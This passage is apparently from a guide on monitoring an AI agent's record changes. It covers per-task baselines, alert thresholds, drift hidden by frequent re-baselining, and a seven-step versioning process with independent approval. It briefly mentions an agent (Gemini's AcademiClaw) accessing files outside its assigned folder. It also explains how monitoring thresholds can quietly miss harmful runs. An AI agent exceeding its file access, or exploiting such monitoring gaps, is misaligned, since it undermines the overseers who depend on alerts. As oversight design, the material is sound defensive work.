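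To do so, the company can have the new agent repeat 100 frozen requests of each type on a copy of the records. It should count the runs above the old baseline's 95th percentile, even if its alerts start at the 99th, because only about one ordinary run in 100 exceeds the 99th. If nothing has changed and the old baseline is accurate, about five runs should exceed the 95th percentile. Ten or more would do so by chance less than 3% of the time, so the company should then build a new baseline. If no run exceeds it, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, the old threshold is probably too high for the new agent and could cause missed alerts. The check for zero runs doesn't work for a type like "inspect", because nearly all of its ordinary runs change nothing.

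A rebuilt baseline treats whatever the new agent does as normal. For example, a baseline from Gemini's AcademiClaw runs would include file access outside the assigned folder. Someone should review the runs behind a higher threshold before the company accepts it. If users didn't ask for the larger effects, the company should correct the agent and keep the old threshold.

### Frozen types or frequent re-clustering

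A fixed list of task types goes out of date as users ask for work its descriptions don't cover, and that work ends up in the fallback type or under the wrong label. Frequent re-clustering keeps the list current, but after each change, alert rates can no longer be compared with earlier ones, and each baseline has fewer comparable runs to draw on.

Frequent rebuilding can also hide a slow change in the agent. Suppose the agent's effects on "update" requests grow by 5% a month, and each month the company sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the previous month's runs. If the labels are correct and nothing changes, about 1% of runs would raise an alert, and 5% growth adds only a few more alerts. After two years, the threshold has risen from 12 records to about 39, although users are still asking for the same corrections. Re-clustering makes this harder to notice because there may be no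 "update" type with a two-year history.

Most companies do better to freeze the types between planned reviews, held perhaps every three months, and to review them early if one of the four tests finds a change. Each review should alter only the types that need it. The company should also keep one reviewed baseline for each type as a fixed reference, and compare every new threshold with both that reference and the previous threshold. In the example, a rule requiring someone to investigate any threshold 25% above its reference would first apply in the fifth month.

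### Moving to a new version

The type descriptions, classifier and thresholds depend on one another, so the company should change them as a single version. A safe change has seven steps:

1. Give one version number to the type descriptions, the classifier with its prompt and cut-offs, and the thresholds. Record which agent model, prompt and tools they apply to, and write the version number into the log of every run.
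2. State which of the four changes made the new version necessary, and attach the test result.
3. Classify the frozen set with both versions. Measure label churn and changed alert decisions, including decisions on the standard harmful effect.
4. Run both versions side by side on new requests for at least a few full weeks. The old version continues to raise alerts, while the new one only records what it would have done.
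5. Have reviewers read every request on which the two versions disagree about an alert. They should see the request before the effects, as in an audit.
6. Map each old type to the new types, and carry over or rebuild its baseline according to the table below.
7. Switch to the new version, and keep the old one ready in case the company has to return to it.

| Change to the type | What happens to the baseline |
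|---|---|
| New name, same requests | Carry it over |
| Two types merged | Combine the past runs, if the effects and thresholds are similar |
| One type divided | Relabel the past runs from their stored requests, and set a separate threshold for each part that has at least 59 runs |
| New type | Limit the kinds of effect, and require a person's approval until there are enough runs |
| Type withdrawn | Archive the baseline, and send any later requests to the fallback type |
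| Same type, but the agent's effects have changed | Rebuild it from reviewed runs of the new agent |

When a task type is split and one of the new types has too few runs, the company can temporarily apply the old threshold to it, but should immediately limit the kinds of effect allowed for each new type. For example, if tasks of one new type only read records, the agent should not have permission to delete records during those tasks, even if the other new type requires it.

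If the agent and the labelling system both need changing, the company should change them at different times. If it changes both on the same day, the side-by-side comparison can still isolate the effect of the labels, but the company loses its record of how the new agent performs under the old types.

Every version also needs a named approver who is responsible for the records the agent can change, such as the head of customer data. The team that investigates the alerts should not be the only approver, because it benefits from any version that raises fewer alerts, even one that does so by missing harmful runs. The approval record should give the date, the reason, the measurements from step 3 and a list of the alerts that the new version would no longer raise.
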